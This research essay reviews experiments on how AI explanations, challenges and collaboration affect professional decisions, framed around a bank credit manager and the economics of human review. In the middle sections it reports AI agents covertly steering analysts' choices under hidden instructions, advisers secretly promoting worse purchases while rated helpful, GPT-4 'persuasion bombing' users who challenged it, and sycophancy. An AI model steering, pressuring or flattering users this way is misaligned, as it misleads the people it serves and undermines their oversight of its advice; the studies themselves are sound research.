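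Two-sided reasons helped most among people who thought they could solve the problem given more time. Their judgements were correct 64.0% of the time with two-sided reasons and 47.4% with the answer alone. The few who said they already knew the answer did worse with two-sided reasons (61.5%) than with no reasons (80.0%). That group is too small to support a conclusion, but an argument against a correct answer could plausibly make someone who had it right doubt it.

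Readers' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how useful the explanations were. They rated one-sided reasons helpful 83.0% of the time and traces 56.5% of the time. Half the answers in the study were wrong, but readers accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful. Their judgements were correct 55.8% of the time in those cases, compared with 66.7% when they found the trace unhelpful. A firm that picks an explanation format by asking its staff which one they like could end up with the one that makes them least careful.

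### How the AI's accuracy changes the result

Palod and colleagues made the AI wrong half the time, while a bank would hardly buy a system that bad. The effect of an explanation on final accuracy depends on p, the share of recommendations that are right:

change in accuracy = p × (rise in acceptance of right answers) − (1 − p) × (rise in acceptance of wrong answers)

When the AI is right half the time (p = 50%), one-sided reasons add 0.5 × 13.6 − 0.5 × 3.8, or 4.9 points, compared with showing the answer alone. Two-sided reasons add 7.3. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, one-sided reasons would add 11.9 points and two-sided reasons would still add 7.3. One-sided reasons would become the better option once the AI was right more than about 64% of the time, because there would be fewer wrong answers to catch.

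A vendor who tests explanations on an accurate system and reports only overall accuracy may therefore recommend the more persuasive kind, a problem Bansal and colleagues identified. With that 90% accurate system, people who read one-sided reasons would make the right call about 71% of the time, but they would be right 90% of the time if they accepted every answer unread. The explanations would look like a success mainly because they led people to reject fewer correct answers.

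### More persuasive wording

If fluent explanations make people more likely to agree with an AI, more persuasive ones might increase agreement further. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this on 320 people recruited online in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Each participant read twenty short profiles and predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. After each prediction, they learned whether they were right. They were also shown GPT-4o's predictions, which were right about 68% of the time on students and about 74% on incomes. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

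Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that accuracy would fall as the wording grew more persuasive, but they found no significant difference in accuracy (p = 0.44). People followed the AI more when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. An extremely persuasive explanation increased their reliance on the AI less than a neutral one did, perhaps because the exaggerated language put readers off. It also made them slower to decide.

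In a further, unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues split the cases by whether the AI was right. Explanations had raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. This is compatible with unchanged accuracy. If the AI is right 70% of the time and people follow it 5 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong, the detection rate falls by 5 points but accuracy rises by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points. An experiment of this size could easily miss that rise.

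Newer models may not change this. Marusich and colleagues generated explanations with more recent models, found the text broadly similar, and expect readers to behave in much the same way.

Explanations can affect what people believe about an AI as well as whether they follow it. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared readers' confidence in a language model's answers with the model's own confidence. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, people who saw the default explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Marusich and colleagues instead measured people's confidence in their own final choices, and found no sign that explanations made that confidence a worse guide to accuracy. But their participants got immediate feedback, whereas a credit manager may wait two years to learn that an approved loan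 was a mistake.

### Trust and responsibility

Those experiments used prose explanations, but lists of weighted factors can cause the same problem. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's, and could then change their own, all without feedback. About half of them also saw SHAP weights for the car's features. The model was 98% accurate, so the researchers corrupted some of its inputs to make it wrong in half the cases.

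On average, each person gave up one correct answer to follow wrong advice and corrected only 0.6 wrong answers, so the advice did more harm than good, as one might expect from an AI no better than random guessing. Seeing the weights made little difference. Its correlation with the number of errors a person adopted was 0.105, which could easily arise by chance among 200 people.

Matschak and colleagues focus instead on how clear people found the AI's reasoning, and report two opposing effects. When trust in the AI's competence and its perceived responsibility for the outcome were held constant, people who found the AI clearer adopted fewer of its errors (a coefficient of −0.255). But these people also considered the AI more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with adopting more errors (0.211 and 0.217). The three figures sum to +0.173, so on balance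 greater perceived clarity was associated with adopting more errors.

The link between this and actual explanations is weak. Showing the weights raised perceived clarity by only 0.192 on the same scale, and 0.192 × 0.173 is about 0.03, which is close to zero. The researchers also measured these attitudes in a survey after the task, so people who had just followed the AI eight times out of twelve might well have called it competent, and held it responsible, to make sense of what they had done. The experiment suggests a way that explanations could make people careless, but it does not establish that they did.

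The part about responsibility still deserves a manager's attention. If the credit manager comes to feel that the system made the decision and their signature only records it, a mistake will seem less like their own, and they will have less reason to look for one.

### Lay readers and experienced doctors

Most participants in these experiments were amateurs at the task, so the results may not apply to professionals. A medical study by Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, allows a direct comparison. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI that explained itself in plain language. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that the explanations improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by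 about 21% when the AI was wrong. Both changes were the largest in the study.

If those figures are percentage points, gains and losses balance when the AI is right 62% of the time (13 × 0.62 ≈ 21 × 0.38). A lay person using a more accurate system would benefit on average but would still be badly misled when it was wrong.

The physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students, who had the textbook knowledge but little practice, deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did. Xu interprets this to mean that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while novices treat the explanation as part of the evidence. But the physicians also became more deferential when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming a view, as the credit manager does.

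Expertise gave less protection at MIT Solve, where written reasons had similar effects on experts and non-experts, according to the early draft. This may be partly because of how experts were defined, since funding a competition does not make someone a good judge of health projects. The task also matters. A doctor who has seen a thousand moles may notice when a description does not fit the picture, but it is much harder to notice when a paragraph is wrong about whether an untried idea is promising.

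### When checking is cheaper than doing the work

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022). In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, they argue that people weigh up whether an explanation is worth engaging with, rather than deferring to AI because of a fixed weakness in human thinking. They tested this by having participants solve mazes with help from a simulated AI, varying how much effort it took to check its answers and how much participants gained by doing so. Explanations reduced overreliance in some of these conditions. In a final study, they adapted a method psychologists use to put a monetary value on mental effort to measure how much different explanations were worth to people.

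A maze suits the argument because anyone can check a proposed route by tracing it, while finding the route means trying dead ends. For many tasks, checking an answer isn't easier than finding one. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier reading-comprehension experiment in which people could check the AI either by doing the exercise themselves or by working through its summary and explanation. Vasconcelos notes that the two were equally hard, so it is unsurprising that people simply accepted the AI's answer.

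The trade-off can be written as a simple condition. A reader will check a recommendation if

q × h × L > c

where q is the chance, in the reader's mind, that the recommendation is wrong, h is the chance that checking would reveal the mistake, L is what the reader personally stands to lose by missing it, and c is the effort of checking. Suppose the credit manager thinks 20% of refusals are wrong, expects to spot half of the wrong ones on inspection, and would lose an hour sorting out a complaint. Checking is then worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 60 = 6 minutes. If it takes 15 minutes, the manager signs. If the explanation says where in the accounts to look and this cuts the time to 4 minutes, the manager checks.

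But the explanation can also change q. If three confident paragraphs persuade the manager that only 5% of such refusals are wrong, checking is worth 1.5 minutes to the manager, who then signs without checking even though a check now takes much less time than before.

This second effect is needed to explain the harmful results. In the latest version of the MIT Solve experiment, screeners caught fewer errors with explanations than without them. If only the effort of checking mattered, they would have ignored explanations that were too laborious to verify and caught just as many errors. The explanations must have made them less suspicious, or given them a justification for rejections they were already inclined to make. The car-price study suggests that L can fall too, if people feel that the AI bears the responsibility.

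With both effects included, the account fits much of the evidence. At MIT Solve, the written reasons swayed people on subjective criteria, which are hard to check, but made no difference on objective ones. In the early draft, screeners who clicked around more after GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on an objective criterion were more likely to overrule the model, particularly when they were shown its reasons. They may have been clicking because they already disagreed. Physicians can check a diagnosis easily because they know what the condition looks like. The students in Palod's experiment could not check the answers, so it makes sense that one-sided reasons and traces did not improve their detection rate.

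*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of support in a set of experiments and also found that the task matters. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), an earlier version titled "The Persuasion Paradox" reported that people caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when they read its explanation and 37.5% when they saw its estimated probability of being right. Cohen and colleagues revised and retitled the paper in August 2026 because the differences among the four kinds of support fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). On logical reasoning problems set out in words, written explanations led to the best performance. This fits the argument that explanations help when they are easy to check, since a reader can compare each step of a written argument with the text of the problem.

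Some results fit this account less well. In Palod's experiment, one-sided reasons and traces led people to accept more right answers without accepting nearly as many more wrong ones, although they were supposed to have no way of telling them apart. Perhaps a sound derivation is easier to recognise than to produce, in which case the participants could check more than the researchers intended. The account is also too easy to fit to the results. Only the maze study directly varied how much effort checking took, and it is easy to decide afterwards that checking must have taken too much effort wherever explanations failed.

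*Beyond the Black Box*, published in *Management Science*, presents a formal model of a decision-maker with limited attention who receives fallible advice from an algorithm, and whose belief in the algorithm's quality changes with the explanation. The model predicts that slight explanations reduce the person's effort without changing accuracy or reliance. Fuller explanations improve accuracy by reducing overreliance, but they also increase underreliance. They have more effect when the task is complex, when the person has little mental capacity to spare, or when the stakes are lower.

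Experiments with language models have mostly not matched the theoretical model's predictions. In Palod's study, one-sided reasons reduced underreliance, with people rejecting 26.0% of right answers instead of 39.6%, but did not reduce overreliance. Marusich's neutral explanations increased reliance, whereas the theoretical model predicts either no change or more scepticism. The most likely reason is that long, fluent text does not necessarily provide a high level of explainability. A language model can write three paragraphs with very little information about how good its recommendation is, and readers may become more confident without learning anything that would help them spot a mistake.

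The model also predicts that fuller explanations can add most to a person's workload when time is short, the task is complex and the person doubts the machine. Managers most need explanations to be quick to use in these same situations.

The manager can check the explanation's claims about cash flow and the large customer against the manufacturer's accounts within minutes. The refusal could still be wrong, for instance if the customer has signed a ten-year contract, or if cash flow fell because the manufacturer bought a machine that has since paid for itself. The manager has to do the credit analysis to find that out, and the explanation doesn't shorten that analysis.

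## What happens when professionals question an AI or work alongside it?

The manager could ask the system whether the large customer has a long contract instead of redoing the credit analysis. Many professionals go further and share the whole job with an AI, which finds the data, does the calculations and drafts the recommendation while they discuss it. The experiments on single recommendations provide little evidence about either practice, because most participants saw only one piece of advice and then answered.

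### Two assignments that looked alike

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, published in *Organization Science*, reports a 2023 experiment that tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The "frontier" is the limit of what AI can do, and it is jagged because an AI may do well at one task and fail at another that professionals consider equally hard. Senior BCG staff designed two assignments to resemble the consultants' ordinary work.

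About half of the consultants worked on 18 small tasks to develop a new shoe for a neglected market, from brainstorming to writing a press release. GPT-4 had done well on such work in pretests. Consultants who used it completed 12.2% more of the tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and graders scored their work about 32% higher.

The other 373 consultants advised a fictional company on which of its brands could grow most. Their spreadsheet looked complete, but their notes from interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the conclusion. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant simply pasted in the materials. They randomly assigned consultants to work alone, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short training in how to use it.

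| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the written advice (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Using GPT-4 lowered the share of correct answers from 84.5% to 70.6%, so consultants missed about one in six of the right answers they would have reached alone. With training, they missed nearly three in ten, although the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.082).

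The graders who scored coherence did not know the right answer. They gave higher marks to advice written with GPT-4, even among recommendations that were wrong. A partner who reviewed these memos for clear argument would have preferred the group that was wrong most often.

The evidence that consultants could not tell where GPT-4 would fail is indirect, because no consultant did both assignments and nobody asked them to predict its failures. They were free to ignore GPT-4, and their results could affect their bonuses, yet they did worse with it than without it. The researchers also used only one assignment chosen because GPT-4 failed at it, and a current model might solve it easily. But a better model would still fail at some tasks, and the consultants' sense of how hard a task was did not show them where GPT-4 would fail.

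### When neither option is wrong

The brand case had a right answer, but many professional decisions do not. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that, in such work, an AI agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a randomised trial of that assumption in October 2026.

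Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 analysts with experience in causal inference, the statistics of working out what caused what, to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. Each worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. The cooperative's board would expand the service if it raised productivity by roughly 3% to 4%, but it had not said what it meant by productivity. The analysts had to settle four questions on the way to a recommendation, listed here as Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets them out:

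| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time (difference-in-differences) | Levels, adjusted for differences between farms |
| Which farms to cover | Those enrolled in the service | The whole membership |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | By production |

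Competent analysts could defend either option in each row. According to a Chinese account, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), each choice could change the estimated gain by several percentage points, easily enough to move it across the board's threshold.

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and a hidden instruction told the agent to argue for that option. The agent had to be honest, not alter the data, and change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. Another coin flip determined whether the agent would favour expanding or discontinuing the service in the final recommendation. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

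On the four analytical decisions, people sided with the agent 86% of the time, where 50% would mean it had no influence. Herdagdelen and colleagues express this as a gap of 72 percentage points, the difference between choosing an option 86% of the time when the agent favours it and 14% of the time when the agent favours the other.

Many of the analysts may have had no opinion to give up. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that the agent stated its preference first in 77% of the decisions, and that in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But analysts who had already taken a side gave it up 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. The paper estimates that the agent's disagreement increased switching by 53 points. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, neither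 experience, education nor trust in AI reliably protected them.

The direct effect on the final recommendation was much smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Each analyst made only one recommendation, so this estimate rests on a quarter as many decisions as the main one. The agent may also have influenced the recommendation indirectly, through the four earlier analytical decisions. In an unplanned analysis, the randomly assigned preferences on those decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. An unplanned analysis of so few people is weaker evidence than the main result, but the explanation is simple. The choice of measure, method, farms and weights largely determines whether the estimate reaches 3%.

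Afterwards, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, and just over half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, some nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They were not necessarily hiding its role, since people justifying a decision usually give their reasons without saying where they heard them, and an analyst whom the agent had persuaded could sincerely hold those reasons. The researchers leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. Either way, a manager reading the justifications would not learn how much the agent had contributed.

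Professionals overlooked outside influence long before language models existed. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, recounts an experiment in which researchers changed the listing prices of houses and asked people to value them. Estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience followed the listing price as closely as students did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgement.

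The agent in Anthropic's trial was honest, and its influence came from what Herdagdelen and colleagues call "making the case for only one option". People may also fail to notice when an adviser works against them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted an AI about ordinary purchases or emotional problems. Some of the advisers secretly promoted an option that was designed to be worse. They shifted preferences towards the worse purchases by up to 38 percentage points, yet 79% to 87% of the people they advised on purchases called them helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser. A firm that asks its analysts whether the agent was useful is therefore unlikely to find out whether it steered them.

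The 86% figure may not carry over to ordinary work. The researchers told the agent to take a side, and an ordinary agent might do so less firmly. They used a single task with artificial data. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, so they had little reason to prefer one measure of productivity over another. Nearly a third had at most two years' professional experience in analysis. A credit analyst with fifteen years' experience of one bank's loan defaults might resist more. The researchers also registered their plan after 17 participants had started, which protects somewhat less against choosing a favourable analysis than registering it first.

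### What deference costs

Herdagdelen and colleagues point out that "overreliance" does not strictly apply in this trial because neither option was wrong. The detection rate is also meaningless because there are no wrong outputs to catch, and a review that looks only for mistakes will find nothing.

A firm can still lose something when an analyst accepts an AI agent's choices without thinking about them. Suppose the credit manager's bank asks an analyst whether to keep offering a certain type of business loan. The analyst can count defaults over one year or two and weight loans equally or by size. A bank that worries about a few large losses should weight by size, while one that wants to serve many small firms might not. If the agent suggests equal weights and the analyst simply accepts, the calculation will be correct, but it won't measure what the bank meant to measure. Turner, a data analyst,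 makes the same point about work that looks sound but depends on choices its author barely considered.

The bank also learns less from agreement among its staff. If five analysts were each equally likely to choose either option, all five would agree about 6% of the time. If each independently followed the same agent 86% of the time, they would all agree 47% of the time (0.86⁵ + 0.14⁵). A committee might take this agreement as strong evidence even though the five analysts had in effect consulted one adviser. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of such a false consensus.

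In the trial, the coin flips sent different analysts in different directions, but an agent without hidden instructions chose the same five options in 91% of test runs, according to KIberblick. An ordinary agent's preferences can also depend on how the subject is described. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gave agents identical numbers under different descriptions. In all three subject areas, the agents reached a positive conclusion most often when the description fitted the model's prior beliefs and least often when it did not.

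Telling agents to hold different opinions may not bring the variety back. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) examined whether immigration reduces support for social policy, a question that many teams of human researchers had already analysed. The human teams' views on immigration had strongly influenced their estimates, but two AI agents told to hold an anti-immigration view produced almost exactly the same average estimates as they had without that instruction. Anthropic's hidden instructions may have worked because they were much more specific, naming the option to argue for.

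The bank can find out how much a set of choices matters by running the analysis with every combination of options. Four decisions with two options each give 2⁴ = 16 versions. If the loan is profitable in 15 of them, it makes little difference whose preferences the analyst followed. If it is profitable in only eight, the result depends on the choices, and somebody at the bank should make them deliberately.

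The analysts would not necessarily have done better alone. Of the 61 people recruited for Anthropic's trial, 11 chose to work without the agent, 新智元 reports. Serious flaws in method or code affected 55% of the analyses done without it (about six of 11) and 6% of those done with it (about three of 50). The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. Because people chose whether to use the agent, the two groups may have differed in other ways that affected their work, so the gap does not measure the agent's effect. Still, the gap is large enough that a firm should hesitate before taking the agent away to protect its analysts' independence.

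How much professionals delegate may also matter. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals thinking aloud as they used the same agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often accepted finishing less so that they could break the task into parts and check the agent's output. Expertise seems to have helped more here than in Anthropic's trial, perhaps because an expert can recognise an invalid analysis but has no error to find when both options are valid.

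### Asking the system to defend its answer

Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 BCG consultants challenged GPT-4's answers on a case about choosing among a clothing company's brands. Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues logged 4,339 prompts and classified the replies.

When consultants asked for clarification or pointed out a problem, GPT-4 usually kept its recommendation and added statistics to support it. When they pressed further, it apologised, praised them and promised greater care, but still kept the recommendation. If they continued, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. In one reply, it apologised for the confusion and then told the consultant, "it seems you did not provide any financial data". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that GPT-4 produced large volumes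 of data and analysis that nobody had asked for, enough to overwhelm a user. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

Most of the consultants may never have challenged GPT-4. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports that the study included 244 consultants, the same number who had GPT-4 for the brand case in the jagged frontier experiment. If the 72 consultants are those in that group who tried to check GPT-4's answer within the chat, they were about 30% of the group.

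Downes, who writes about education and technology, finds the study dated because it used a 2023 model, and doubts that the case has a correct answer. That doubt is fair for strategy cases in general, but if this was the case from the jagged frontier experiment, 84.5% of the consultants who worked without AI reached the same answer. Downes's stronger objection is that a language model asked to validate its answer responds much as a person would. An honest adviser who was right would also reply to a challenge with more evidence. Because the study used only one case, on which GPT-4 tended to be wrong, it cannot show whether GPT-4 defended right answers differently.

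Newer models still use persuasion. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examined five language models in everyday conversations that did not necessarily call for persuasion. It found persuasion in virtually all the conversations, mostly as appeals to logic or numbers. But the audit did not test how models respond when a professional challenges a wrong business recommendation, so it does not show that current models keep defending one as GPT-4 did.

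The opposite failure, sycophancy, may be at least as common. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) defines it as tailoring answers to what the user probably wants to hear instead of what is accurate. A sycophantic AI may agree too much or, less obviously, adopt the user's framing and play down inconvenient evidence. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested whether models changed their positions over several turns of argument, and found a trend towards sycophancy in newer models. However, the frontier models in Zhou and colleagues' experiments rarely adopted a wrong suggestion about trivia. A credit manager cannot assume either behaviour without testing the particular model.

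If the manager writes, "I think you're making too much of that one customer," a sycophantic system withdraws the refusal. The manager feels vindicated, but the system might have done the same if the objection had been nonsense.

How much a challenge reveals depends on how differently the system reacts when it is right and when it is wrong. As before, p is the share of recommendations that are right. Let a be the chance that the system keeps a right one when challenged, and b the chance that it keeps a wrong one. If it keeps its recommendation, the probability that it is right is

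pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

In an invented example, a system is right 80% of the time and, when questioned, keeps 90% of its right recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones. If it keeps its recommendation, the probability that it is right rises only from 80% to 86%. If it backs down, the probability falls to 50%, so the manager has a reason to look again but no idea which answer is correct. If a system always defends its recommendations or always backs down, questioning it leaves the probability at 80%. The bank could estimate both rates by challenging the system on old cases with known outcomes, but few managers who ask "Are you sure?" have those numbers.

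Asking the same system to justify itself is therefore a weak check, even when the reply is long and specific. If GPT-4 missed the point of the interview notes, more statistics from the spreadsheet could not fix that. Questions are more useful when they lead to evidence outside the conversation. "Which document shows how long the customer is committed for?" is a better question than "Are you sure?", because the manager can open the contract and read the date. If the contract is not in the file, the manager has to ask the manufacturer for it.

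## Which decisions can be delegated, and which need review?

Phoning the manufacturer to ask for a contract takes the credit manager's time, and a bank with thousands of applications cannot do that for every file. It has to choose which applications justify the expense of human review. That depends first on whether the reviewer improves the AI's decisions.

### Whether a person adds anything

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, how well an AI did alone, and how well the two did together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so they mostly tested systems older than today's chatbots. Across 370 comparisons, people with AI help did better on average than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse on average than either the people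 alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

When the task was to choose among fixed options, such as approving or refusing a loan, people and AI together scored 0.27 lower than the better of the two alone. When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, they scored 0.19 higher. The gain comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

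Relative skill mattered more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Two tasks from a single research group, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for both, show the pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
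| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. People who are bad at spotting fake reviews can't reliably tell which of the AI's answers to reject.

The result might already have been out of date, because *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the analysis found no overall effect when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. In October 2026, however, the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update covering only generative AI. They had AI agents find the experiments and extract the numbers, which produced 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI help again beat people without it, by 0.53, and again fell short of the better of the person or the AI working alone, by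 0.35.

The shortfall is less certain than the gain because most researchers never tested the AI alone. The shortfall estimate comes from 171 comparisons in 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. In the update, combinations also did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. People improved more when the AI gave explanations, but Bansal and colleagues' warning about AI systems that are more accurate than their users also applies here.

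A loan officer could object that an AI has only the file, while a person may know things that aren't in it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this in medicine. The researchers asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays, with or without the patient's clinical history, and with or without predictions from an AI that had only the image. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged the readings against the pooled opinion of five specialists.

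The radiologists' average error fell by 4% when they saw the patient's history, but it didn't fall when they saw the AI's predictions, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them and they moved their estimates towards its predictions. They read the images better when the AI gave a condition a very low probability and worse when it gave an intermediate one, and these effects cancelled out.

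Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also treated it as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray. A credit manager would make the second mistake if they noticed weak cash flow in the accounts and then became more confident about refusing credit because it also appeared in the AI's explanation.

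The researchers calculated who should read each image, valuing a radiologist's time at $10 a case. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should read almost every image. As that cost rises, radiologists should read up to 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. *Reimagining AI in Radiology* (Applied Radiology, 2025) describes an editorial in which Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the study, and Topol also call for clearly separate roles. But the AI in the experiment gave only probabilities, and the study leaves open whether the result holds for generative AI, which can answer a radiologist's questions.

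In the model from *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the best decider may be the person with AI help, the person alone or the AI alone, depending on how capable the AI is and how much its information overlaps with the person's. For example, a bank gains little from a reviewer who knows only the accounts the AI has read, but it may gain a lot from one who has visited the borrower's factory.

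### Sending each case to the right decider

The AI and the staff can also split the cases between them. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested this with people recruited online, who judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and saw GPT-4o's estimate of the chance that each statement was true. When that estimate was 50%, they were right 62% of the time, so their judgment improved on its estimate. When GPT-4o was confident, they would have done better to copy it.

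From these results, the researchers worked out which statements to leave to the AI, and tried several arrangements on new participants:

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| A person, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| A person, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise a person without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise a person with its estimate | 74.9% |

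Nearly all of the improvement over the AI alone came from choosing whether the AI or a person should judge each statement. Showing people the AI's estimate for the uncertain statements added 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

People have less to add when the AI is more accurate. The researchers predicted results for GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, assuming that people would respond to its estimates as they had to GPT-4o's. The AI alone would get 86.4% of statements right. If a person made every decision after seeing the AI's estimate, accuracy would fall to 83.0%, which is 34 more errors per thousand statements than the AI alone would make. The best division of work between people and the AI would send 13.9% of statements to people and reach 86.7%, only 0.3 percentage points above the AI alone.

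These participants were amateurs with less at stake and less relevant knowledge than a credit manager, so a bank shouldn't expect the same percentages. But it can run the same comparison on closed files with known outcomes, measuring how well its staff alone, the AI alone and the two together perform before it decides whether to pay for review.

### The break-even error rate

Accuracy counts all errors equally, but they rarely cost the same. To work out whether a review is worth its cost, the bank needs to know how often the AI is wrong and what each kind of mistake costs. From here on, p is the chance that a recommendation is wrong (in the earlier formulas, it was the share that were right). L is the loss when a wrong recommendation takes effect, c is the cost of one review, and K is the cost of overturning a correct recommendation. As before, d is the detection rate and f is the false override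 rate.

Without review, the expected loss on each case is pL. With review, the bank pays for the reviewer's time, still suffers the errors the reviewer misses, and adds a few mistaken overrides:

c + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fK

Review pays when this total is less than pL, which simplifies to

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·K

The left side is the loss that the reviewer prevents, and the right side is what the review costs, including the damage it does. Solving for p gives the break-even error rate:

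p = (c + fK) / (dL + fK)

Suppose the AI recommends approving a loan. If the borrower defaults, the bank loses $20,000, and if a reviewer turns away a good borrower, it loses $4,000 in profit. A review costs $50. The reviewer catches 60% of the bad loans and wrongly overturns 3% of the good ones. Review breaks even when the share of bad loans among the AI's recommended approvals is (50 + 120) / (12,000 + 120), or about 1.4%.

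| Reviewer | AI's error rate | Loss prevented per case | Cost of review per case | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (d = 60%, f = 3%) | 4% | $480 | $165.20 | $314.80 |
| Careful (d = 60%, f = 3%) | 0.5% | $60 | $169.40 | −$109.40 |
| Mostly defers (d = 5%, f = 1%) | 4% | $40 | $88.40 | −$48.40 |

When the AI is wrong only 0.5% of the time, most of the cost of review comes from mistaken overrides. The careful reviewer turns away about ten good borrowers for every bad loan caught, so review would lose money even if the reviewer's time were free.

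The reviewer who mostly defers costs the bank money even at an error rate of 4%. A larger loan does not necessarily make this review pay, because it also brings in more profit, so K rises along with L. On a loan ten times the size, the same reviewer would prevent $400 in losses at a cost of $434. The loan would have to be more than 31 times the original size for the review to break even. Even when the stakes are high, review is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches enough errors, and detection rates can fall as staff get used to a system that is usually right.

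### Approvals, refusals and different kinds of error

The manufacturer's case is a refusal, so the costs are reversed. A wrong refusal loses the bank $4,000 in profit, while overturning a right one leaves it with a $20,000 bad loan. With the careful reviewer, the break-even error rate becomes (50 + 600) / (2,400 + 600), or 21.7%. At an error rate of 4%, reviewing a refusal prevents $96 in losses on average and costs $626. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), written for environmental decisions, also sets the loss according to the AI's answer. A single review policy for both approvals and refusals would probably be wrong for one of them.

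But the $4,000 is only the bank's loss, and the formula doesn't specify whose losses to include in L. If the refusal also costs the manufacturer $60,000 in lost business and the bank counts that loss, L rises to $64,000 and the break-even error rate falls to about 1.7%. At an error rate of 4%, review is now well worth its cost.

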